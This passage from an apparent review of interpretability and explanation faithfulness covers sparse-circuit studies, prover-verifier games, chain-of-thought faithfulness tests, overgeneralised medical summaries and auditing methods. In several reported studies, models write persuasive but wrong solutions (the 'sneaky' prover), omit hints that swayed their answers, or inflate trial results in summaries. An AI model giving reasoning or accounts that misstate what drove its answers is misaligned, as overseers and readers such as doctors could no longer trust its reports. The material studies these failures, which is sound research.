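These tests changed the original model, so they are good evidence that it contains a general mechanism for verb forms. They don't prove that the mechanism is active when the model recalls the real licence, because a strong enough intervention could change the output even if it weren't. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that either account could be right, since the model may use a lookup table and the ordinary transcoder may have introduced intermediate steps that the model doesn't use. The difference matters for predicting how the model completes an altered licence, because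 a general mechanism should adapt to the change better than a memorised passage.

### Training a model with few connections

The other approach avoids imitation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models with almost all of their weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had so few connections that spreading one concept over many neurons was no longer practical.

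The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the limit) with the same overall prediction error.

Some of the circuits were small enough to understand completely. In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that chose the closing mark had 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron marked the position of the opening quotation mark, and another was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions, then copied the second neuron's value from the marked position to the end of the text.

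Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging the number of opening brackets per token. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the full model to close long nested lists incorrectly. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers had correctly predicted a mistake that they hadn't used to build their account of the circuit, which is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than matching outputs on the original task.

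Making a model's weights sparser without changing its total size made the model easier to read but its predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, and adding zero weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed made models more accurate and their circuits smaller. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, partly because current hardware handles scattered weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

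### Circuits that pruning can create

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read at once, so comparing circuit sizes depends on a second procedure, called pruning. Pruning gives every unit an on-off switch. When a unit is off, its activation stays fixed at its average over ordinary text. Pruning then adjusts the switches to reduce both the task error and the number of units left on, aiming for a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

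In 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work with small models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. On two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and these circuits looked readable. On a task about question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. Four further tests, however, suggested that pruning can produce circuits that the model doesn't use.

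One test used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Rita went home", the circuit had to continue with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Ordinary text doesn't follow this rule, so the model had no reason to learn it. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed only about 10 units, but a circuit of 30 would normally look like a good explanation too.

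This is possible because choosing which units to keep is itself a powerful form of training. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 units out of 1,000, and the program searches for a combination that gives the desired answers. Suppose one unit strongly raises the score for "when" and another lowers it by the same amount, so that they cancel out in the full model. Switching off the second unit leaves a circuit that outputs "when", even though the full model would not.

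The other tests compared units before and after pruning:

- In the full model, an attention head looked mainly at the person's name. In the pruned circuit, it looked at every word equally, and the circuit relied on units that were active only on names.
- One unit was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. Another detected questions only after pruning.

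The last test used different prompts from those used for pruning. The models had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. Pruning used only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can complete these by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was still right 81% of the time on those sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. The researcher ran pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target on the original sentences. Many of those 77 had found the second rule and gave the correct word a probability near zero on sentences where both people had the same gender.

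These circuits fail the test for a harmless simplification, because they get the difference-maker wrong and users can't detect the error from the circuits' score on the task. However, the researcher changed one detail of the method, setting switched-off units to zero instead of to their average. This usually gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 100 units. So the results show that pruning can mislead, but not how often it did so in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

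Gao and colleagues checked that each circuit could do its task and that the full model's performance dropped sharply when they removed the circuit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied both checks to 16 circuits from another small model. With 20 neurons each, 14 circuits gave the expected word at least 95% of its original probability, and removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in 11 cases. In some of the others, the model seemed to have a second route to the same word. Removal shows that the model needs some of a circuit's units, but not that those units do the same job in the full model as in the circuit. The replication found problems on this second point.

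### Testing sparse models without pruning

The researcher who did the replication points out that these results are not evidence against sparse training itself. The nonsense circuit came from the search over switches, and a similar search might also create false circuits in a dense model. But the replication weakens one argument for sparse training, because nobody yet knows whether the 16-fold difference would remain under a more faithful extraction method.

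Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested sparse models without extracting circuits. They set one weight to zero and recorded which words the model then predicted differently. A separate language model wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". The researchers then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else instead undid no more than 25%. They repeated the test on ten samples of new text to rule out lucky matches.

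| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a public dense model | 0.4% |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because those models have the same design and training text. Sparse training made individual weights about six times as likely to have a rule, without any pruning. This is the best evidence so far that sparse training changes the model and not only the circuits people extract from it.

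Even so, the method found no reliable rule for at least 85% of the nonzero weights. Some may follow rules that the method can't express, because it only considers nearby words. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. All of the new text resembled the training text, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't know whether the rules would hold for other kinds of text.

How a network becomes sparse may also matter. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that deleting weights from a trained image model split the remaining weights into more separate groups, but did not do the same for its computation. Gao and colleagues limited their models' connections during training, so the models had a chance to learn simpler methods.

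Even a fully understood sparse model would be different from the dense models people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to work with a dense one that was already trained, using "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. They picked the part of the sparse model that tracks the type of quotation mark, changed its activation from the value for a double mark to the value for a single one, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

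Like a transcoder, a bridged model is an imitation, so it may not compute the same way as the model it imitates. The quotation-mark test shows that the bridge can find and change the relevant information in the dense model, but not that both models use that information the same way. Bridging a whole frontier model would also take far too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception. That would take much less compute, but a circuit that explains the examples of deception in its training data could still be wrong about other kinds of deception, just as the pruned circuits were wrong about sentences with two people of the same gender.

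## Does training for readable text make the text less accurate?

Reading a circuit takes a specialist, but language models also write ordinary sentences about their own answers and about the world. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reasoning doesn't match how the model reached its answer, it misdescribes the model, as Claude does when it claims to add by carrying digits but uses a different method. A model's summary of a medical trial for a busy reader can instead misdescribe the world, for example by making a drug sound better tested than it is.

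### Measuring readable and faithful reasoning

Researchers measure how legible a text is by asking people or another language model to rate it, or by testing whether readers can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Neither method measures faithfulness, because a clear and correct argument may have nothing to do with how the model chose its answer. Most tests of faithfulness change something and observe the effect:

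- **Hints.** The researcher adds a hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is A". If the model's answer changes, its reasoning should mention the hint.
- **Early answers.** The researcher cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer. If the model can already answer correctly, the rest of the reasoning probably did little work.
- **Inserted mistakes.** The researcher puts an error into the reasoning. If the model relies on its reasoning, the error should affect the answer.
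- **Prediction.** Someone who has read the reasoning should be better at predicting how the model will answer similar questions.

### Solutions that people can check

For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained OpenAI models to solve grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, the solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

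To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier that had used about a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

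The next verifier then trained on the new solutions. By the end, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as those of the starting model, but accuracy had improved only half as much as it did under the reward for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% with the legibility training and 80% with the reward for correct answers alone.

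The sneaky solutions show that readable text can be wrong. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution went through the steps in order and in clear sentences but multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, so it gave the father's age as 75. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people got worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on.

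The helpful solutions stayed accurate because their reward also depended on the known answer to each problem. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, accuracy could fall below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting solutions generally delayed this collapse, and with some of the larger verifiers it didn't occur during a full training run.

Kirchner and colleagues also warn that they may have overestimated the tax, because the prover had to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same text. They suggested that a second model could rewrite the first one's solutions. Kim and Lee tested this by training a solver only for correct answers, then training a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. On 1,024 problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9%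 of the time. A single model trained in a game like the original one scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of this gap may exist because the single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This establishes only fidelity, because a translation could meet the criterion even if the translator replaced the solver's method with a neater one. That replacement doesn't matter to someone who wants to check the answer, but it could mislead someone who wants to know how the solver works.

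The Chinese company DeepSeek used a milder reward for its reasoning model R1, which mixed languages in its reasoning during training. The reward increased with the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent, while maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. The scores may have changed so little because the reward restricted only the language of the reasoning, not its length or structure.

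### Readable reasoning as training material

Developers often train small models on reasoning written by larger models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of text for this purpose: R1's raw reasoning, summaries of it, explanations another model wrote afterwards, and correct solutions that a program generated by picking out the relevant facts. They trained four models on each kind, using questions about events that overlap in time. They also asked 100 people to rate the texts, 25 for each kind.

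R1's raw reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but people found it the hardest to follow, rating it about 3.4 out of 5 on average. The program's solutions helped the models least, though they scored between 4.5 and 4.9 on every readability question.

The texts differed in more than readability. R1's reasoning is long, which may give a small model more to learn from. The study therefore shows that the most readable text isn't always the most useful for training, but it doesn't show that readability made the text less useful. A related study by the same team, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), also found that models trained on incorrect reasoning sometimes gave more accurate final answers than models trained on correct reasoning.

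### Reasoning that other models can follow

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, tried to make reasoning more faithful by rewarding a model when other models could follow its reasoning. They cut off the reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three listener models each continued the reasoning from every cut without seeing the original answer. The first model earned one point, up to nine in total, each time a listener reached the same answer, whether or not that answer was right.

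Their full method, REMUL, adds a second stage that trains the model on correct final answers without directly training the text of the reasoning. The table compares it with simpler rewards for one model, Qwen3-14B, and shows the average change, in points, across four reasoning tests. "Hints mentioned" is the share of cases in which the model cited a hint that had changed its answer. Another language model rated legibility.

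| Training | Accuracy | Hints mentioned | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener agreement only | −3.2 | +4.1 | +1.5 |
| Correct answers only | +2.8 | −2.3 | −2.1 |
| Both in a single reward | −1.5 | −2.2 | about 0 |
| REMUL (agreement, then correct answers) | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.9 |

With either reward alone, legibility and faithfulness rose or fell together, while accuracy changed in the opposite direction. Combining the two in a single reward made the model worse than before on accuracy and hints, but training in two stages improved all three measures.

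The changes in legibility are small, and the original model already scored about 93 out of 100. The listener reward also can't measure faithfulness directly. If a model follows a hint but writes a persuasive argument for the same answer, the listeners will still agree with it. However, the model mentioned hints more often after training, which suggests that this wasn't the main effect.

Sivakumaran and colleagues also tried rewarding the model directly for mentioning hints. The share of hints mentioned rose by almost 13 points, but accuracy fell by about 5 points. The model also did worse than the original on the early-answer and inserted-mistake tests on all four datasets, which suggests that it relied on its reasoning less than before.

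### Shorter reasoning

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers also train models to keep it short. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to do this on three models, in 15 settings. One method cuts off any response that exceeds a length limit, another gives the model a target length, and the third rewards responses that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

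They measured faithfulness by prediction. Other language models saw a question, such as whether a particular patient has diabetes, along with the trained model's answer. They then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without its reasoning and then with it. If a₀ is their accuracy without the reasoning and a₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

If the reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, for example, the score is 0.12/0.40, or 30%.

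The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. In one model, Olmo3-7B, giving a target length made the reasoning about 70% shorter and reduced the score from 38.4% to around 21%. The main reason was that the trained models answered less consistently. If a model gives different answers to the same question, no explanation can let a reader predict its answer every time. Across the 15 settings, changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

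On the diabetes questions, for example, Olmo3-7B initially answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others, and its reasoning described glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target length, it answered "yes" 91% of the time for diabetic glucose, about half the time for prediabetic glucose and a quarter of the time for normal glucose. The score fell from 76.7% to 11.8% because the reasoning still described glucose as the main factor, but the answers no longer followed glucose as reliably.

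Some of the loss came from the text. Even before training, Olmo3-7B dismissed genetic risk in its reasoning about one patient, then gave a different answer for a second patient who differed only in genetic risk. All three predictors got its answer for the second patient wrong. In cases like this, where a small change reverses the answer, reading the original models' reasoning lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Training lowered it by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

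Very short reasoning can also leave out something that influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on medical questions with an added sentence that suggested a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it. When the model gave the suggested answer, its original reasoning left out the suggestion 6% of the time. After training, this rose to 40% at the shortest target length. But shorter reasoning isn't always less faithful. The reward for being shorter than other attempts shortened the same model's reasoning by 65% and raised its prediction score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

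### Mentioning a factor only if it mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward a model for naming a factor if and only if it changed the decision. Their method works on explanations that the model writes after it has answered:

1. Ask the model a question and record its decision. For example, why did Jordan stay late to finish a colleague's report? The model answers "to be helpful".
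2. Insert a word and ask again. If Jordan "secretly" stayed late and the model now answers "to take credit", the word influenced the decision.
3. Ask the model to explain the second decision, and check whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.
4. Give a reward of 1 if the word was influential and the model mentioned it, or if it was neither influential nor mentioned. Otherwise give 0.

The inserted word is influential in half of the training examples, so a model that always or never mentions it gets only half of the possible reward.

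Cheah and colleagues scored two models by the correlation between whether inserted text influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Scores started near zero. After training on inserted words, they reached 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. After training on inserted opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they reached 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. If the two possible errors are equally common, a model with a score of s gets (1 + s)/2 of the cases right, so 0.40 corresponds to 70% and 0.66 to 83%.

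In a separate experiment, the models were trained to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became much better at detecting this influence but still didn't mention it when asked to explain their decisions.

The actual improvement may be smaller than the measured one. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions were influential, and they didn't update the labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that the model's decisions may have drifted towards the old labels. They also didn't measure performance on the original tasks, so any loss of accuracy is unknown. The skill carried over to new datasets, but hardly at all between inserted words and inserted opinions.

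The reward tests whether an explanation mentions a factor that made a difference more directly than listener agreement does, but it tests only one inserted factor at a time. An explanation that mentions "secretly" but misstates everything else still earns the full reward. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which Cheah and colleagues warn may leave out context that people need.

### Summaries that claim too much

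Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping the numbers or the group it applied to, restating a past-tense result in the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

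In one case, a trial found that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the summaries that some of the models wrote of them, contained at least one broad conclusion.

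| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Most models did worse when asked for accuracy. For 100 full-length medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

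The trial's result applies to the doses tested over 26 weeks. A summary that omits these limits is harmless for a reader who only wants to know whether the drug can lower blood sugar, but it can mislead a doctor planning years of treatment, who can't tell from it how long the trial lasted.

Some cases in these figures are minor. They include a summary that changed the finding that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind to the claim that coffee "does not" increase them. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries only with the papers, so some of the broader claims may be true. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and current models may do better or worse.

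The study is weaker evidence about training for readability because the researchers asked for summaries, not simple language, and didn't compare models before and after any particular training. They suggest that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable claims, so models learn to leave out qualifications. This is plausible but untested. Training also isn't the only influence, since removing most of the randomness from the models' word choice reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

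### Which rewards create a conflict

These experiments don't support a general conflict between readability and accuracy. REMUL improved both, and translating finished solutions kept almost all of the solver's accuracy. The conflict is clearest when a reward depends only on convincing a reader who can't detect the errors, as in the experiment where the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. If Peters and Chin-Yee are right about human raters, overgeneralised summaries are a milder case, since a rater who hasn't read the trial can't see which limits the summary leaves out.

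Accuracy also fell when the same text had to both solve the problem and be readable, as in the original prover-verifier game and REMUL's single combined reward. Using separate models to solve the problem and write the readable text avoids most of that loss, but it weakens the connection between the text and the process that produced the answer. A hospital could use a translator to get readable arguments that are as accurate as the solver's, and still not know why the solver recommended a treatment.

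## What can an auditor learn from inputs and outputs?

An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a consumer group, often has no access to a model's weights or activations, but may still be able to submit cases and see the model's decisions and the developer's explanations. A simplification is harmless if it keeps the difference-makers, has a known range, and reaches a user who knows that range. Inputs and outputs give some evidence on all three conditions.

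### Agreement group by group

Developers commonly report fidelity as a single average, which can hide complete failure on a small group. In the running example, the one-split tree agrees with the network on 95% of cases but on none of the rare group, which makes up the other 5%. An auditor can measure fidelity separately for each group to check whether the explanation has dropped a difference-maker, at least for people who want to know what the model will decide about them.

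An auditor who draws cases at random may never see the problem. The chance that n random cases all miss the rare group is 0.95ⁿ, so the auditor needs 59 cases for a 95% chance of drawing at least one member of the group. The auditor could easily dismiss a single disagreement as a stray error, and would need 181 cases for a 95% chance of drawing at least five members.

An auditor who chooses the cases needs far fewer queries. The auditor can take any case, switch the person's group membership and leave x alone. The network's answer changes and the tree's does not, so two queries show that the tree has dropped a difference-maker. Sullivan's elimination rule is based on this idea. But the auditor has to think of switching that feature. Switching features one at a time will also miss an exception that needs three unusual values at once, unless the starting case already has two of them.

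Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured these gaps in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four standard datasets, explained them with four methods, and calculated how far each explanation's fidelity in the worst-served group fell below the average. The table shows the results for LIME, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Groups compared | Gap for neural network | Gap for logistic regression |
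|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Defendant reoffends | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Average fidelity was above 85% throughout, so the averages alone gave little reason to worry. In the law data, LIME matched the network on at most about 79% of cases in the worst-served group. Surrogates for the whole network also had large gaps on that dataset, of 13.5 points for an additive model and 11.5 for a small decision tree. The gaps for logistic regression were smaller, perhaps because LIME's formulas are linear too.

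The worst-served group can be the majority. In the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes and was 6.9 points below average for the worse-served sex. For both figures to hold, that sex must make up about two thirds of the people, which in this dataset means men. An auditor who checked only the groups that usually suffer discrimination could miss a gap like this.

When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features in an explanation, as developers often do to keep explanations readable, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its scores then add up to the model's exact output. They also tried to close the gaps by giving more weight to the cases that explanations got wrong, which helped LIME on three of the four datasets when it explained a neural network. Balancing the groups in the training data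 did little for decision trees, and in one case made the gap substantially larger. They therefore advise developers to tell users about any gaps that remain.

The auditor also has to decide which errors to count. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate matches the model's difference in "yes" rates between two groups only if the surrogate's average error is the same in both. Wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers cancel in this average, so the one-split tree can still show how often the model gives each group a "yes", even though the tree is wrong about every member of the rare group.

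The gap between groups can be small because the model nearly always gives the same answer, which almost any explanation can match. After Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the law-school network to treat racial groups more equally, the average gap for decision trees fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the retrained network predicted that over 99% of students would pass.

A pass also covers only the groups that were tested. Balagopalan and colleagues didn't test combinations such as Black women, because the samples would have been too small. Equal fidelity across groups also doesn't establish faithfulness. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that even if features get equal scores across groups, some groups may be less able to understand the explanations and act on them.

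### Cases unlike the familiar ones

An auditor who has a fidelity score for each group can calculate the overall fidelity when only the mix of groups changes. The scores don't measure fidelity on kinds of case outside those groups. The condition about a known range requires knowing where an explanation stops working, and to learn that, the auditor has to test the explanation on new kinds of case.

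In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They first trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to close each bracket with the matching type, so "{[()]" should continue with "}". They tested the models only on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening bracket.

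The researchers simplified the attention head in the second layer, which finds the bracket that needs closing. The head assigns lists of numbers to each position and compares them to decide how much attention each earlier position gets. They tried three simplifications:

- keeping only the few directions in which the lists vary most;
- replacing each list with the nearest of a small number of typical lists;
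- giving all the attention to the highest-scoring position, instead of spreading it over several.

They fitted the first two simplifications using 1,000 training strings, while the third doesn't depend on data. Researchers often use simplifications like these to work out what a head does, and usually assume that the simplified head behaves like the original. Friedman and colleagues put each simplified head back into the model and compared the model's answers with those of the original model on three kinds of new string: familiar arrangements of brackets with different bracket types, arrangements that never occurred in training, and deeper nesting than in training.

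With a head reduced to only four directions, the model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated what the original had learned. Replacing lists with typical ones had the same effect.

Concentrating all the attention on one position led to the opposite mistake. This simplified model matched the original on both familiar and new arrangements, but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time. The original sometimes gave the most attention to the correct bracket but still got the answer wrong because of the attention it gave to others, and the simplification removed that source of error. This mistake is more dangerous for a safety auditor,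 because the simplified model would get some cases right that the real one gets wrong.

The errors suggest why the other two simplifications failed. Both simplifications kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even level of nesting, which is often enough to find the right bracket in easy strings, but they lost finer distinctions that the original model needed for harder ones. With eight directions, the simplified model made much the same mistakes as the original at shallow levels, but at levels 11 and 12 it also failed in cases where the original succeeded. A feature that accounts for little of the variation in familiar data may still make a difference to how the model handles unfamiliar data.

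Friedman and colleagues then tested larger models, with four layers of four heads each, that predicted the next character in computer code. They trained these models on Java functions nested up to three levels deep and simplified one head at a time. When the original model predicted a character correctly, the simplified models agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, which were not in the training data.

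The gap was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which a model can often predict from nearby text, and largest for names that had appeared earlier in the function, which the model has to copy exactly. Simplifying one head that seemed to do this copying reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. But there was no visible gap on Java code with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other clues in the text also indicate which bracket comes next, so an imprecise head does less harm.

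Anyone who can run both models can repeat these comparisons, because they require only outputs, but building the simplified model requires access to the internals. The experiments used small models and changed one part at a time, so they don't show how large the gaps would be in a current frontier model. They do show that a model can pass one test on unfamiliar data and fail another. The version with concentrated attention passed on new arrangements but failed on deeper nesting, while the simplified code models passed on deeper nesting but failed on new languages.

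An auditor should therefore choose new cases based on how people plan to use the explanation, and write down what the explanation predicts before running the model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about theories of AI in general in *Position*. They argue that a correct prediction about a situation nobody had considered is evidence of how widely a theory applies, whereas a description of behaviour researchers have already seen is not.

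### Do readers know where the explanation stops?

The ideal gas law rarely misleads physicists because, as Sullivan notes, they generally know enough physics to recognize its idealizations. A loan applicant given a list of feature scores usually has no such background. An auditor can test whether readers know the limits of an explanation by giving it to them and asking questions, including some that can't be answered from it.

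Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, ran such a test with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. A neural network scored applications for a higher credit-card limit using six features. Each participant saw either SHAP scores for how much each feature had contributed to an applicant's result, or curves showing how the result would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same.

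Participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". For example, SHAP scores show that an applicant's number of loans lowered the result, but not whether a higher number would raise the result or lower it further.

People who saw SHAP scores answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly, but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. People who saw the curves recognised 16.4%. All of them had received a short note describing what their explanation showed, so a note like this is not enough to meet the condition that the user knows the range.

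Interviews with nine other people suggest how the mistakes arise. When an explanation didn't contain the answer, participants assumed something about how the explanation worked and based an answer on that. All nine tried to rank the features by importance from the curves, for example by assuming that the feature with the steepest curve mattered most. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual explanation were the ones that had mattered most. Showing participants several explanations side by side didn't reliably help, because some took apparent agreement between two explanations as proof that they had read the first one correctly.

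Xuan and colleagues also tested a chatbot that told people when their question went beyond the explanation, and why. After using it, people with SHAP scores recognised 21 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions, but still got about half of them wrong. A fuller version also offered a second explanation that answered the question. People who had used this version got 76% of all ten questions right with SHAP scores and 72% with curves. They took the test without the chatbot, so they had learned something about the explanations. Some may have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, but that can't explain the whole improvement, because they also did better on the answerable questions.

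Another way to test readers is to have them predict the model's decisions, with the option of not answering. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) compared LIME with the method it introduces, using 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. An anchor is a rule that states when it applies, such as "if the person has never married and has no capital gains or losses, the model predicts an income of $50,000 or less". The method looks for rules that hold in at least 95% of the cases they cover. The students saw one or two explanations, then predicted the model's decision for each of ten new people or answered "I don't know". The table gives the results for the income data as approximate numbers per 100 cases.

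| Explanations seen | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 36 | 20 |
| One from LIME | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| One anchor | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| Two from LIME | 71 | 8 | 21 |
| Two anchors | 54 | 8 | 38 |

After one LIME explanation, students made more correct predictions than after one anchor, but they were also confidently wrong in 28 cases out of 100. With an anchor they made no wrong predictions, because they could see which people the rule didn't cover. Anchors lost this advantage on the same dataset when students saw two explanations of each kind. On data about reoffending, anchors had an advantage only after two explanations. Students were right on about 98% of the cases they attempted after one explanation of either kind, but after two they were right on 73% with LIME and 96% with anchors. Stating which cases an explanation covers seems to make accuracy more dependable,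 though students make fewer predictions.

Trained users also have trouble near a model's decision boundary, where a small change in the input can reverse the decision. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested 46 people with experience of machine learning or data science. Participants understood SHAP explanations significantly less well for cases near the boundary. Seeing counterfactual cases and cases the model had got wrong helped them predict its behaviour. An auditor should therefore ask about borderline cases and mistakes, which a developer choosing examples for a demonstration might leave out.

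In a trial run, Jalali and colleagues noticed that participants relied on their existing beliefs about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the explanation. For the main study, the researchers replaced the feature names with labels such as "F1". An auditor who keeps the real names should include a group that sees no explanation, since people may predict the model's output correctly from common sense alone.

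In a small study of 16 students, *Transferable XAI* (2026) found that students who understood the explanation of one AI system tended to apply it to a second system with a different task. One participant multiplied the new case's attributes by the first system's weights, although the second system used different weights.

In the running example, the auditor could show readers the one-split tree and ask what the network will decide for a member of the rare group. A reader who confidently gives the tree's answer will be wrong every time. If the developer adds "this rule does not apply to members of the group", and readers then answer "cannot tell", the same tree becomes a harmless way to explain decisions about everyone else. Good answers show only that readers know the limits the developer has stated. If those limits are wrong, readers who rely on them will make the same mistakes.

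### How many cases an auditor needs

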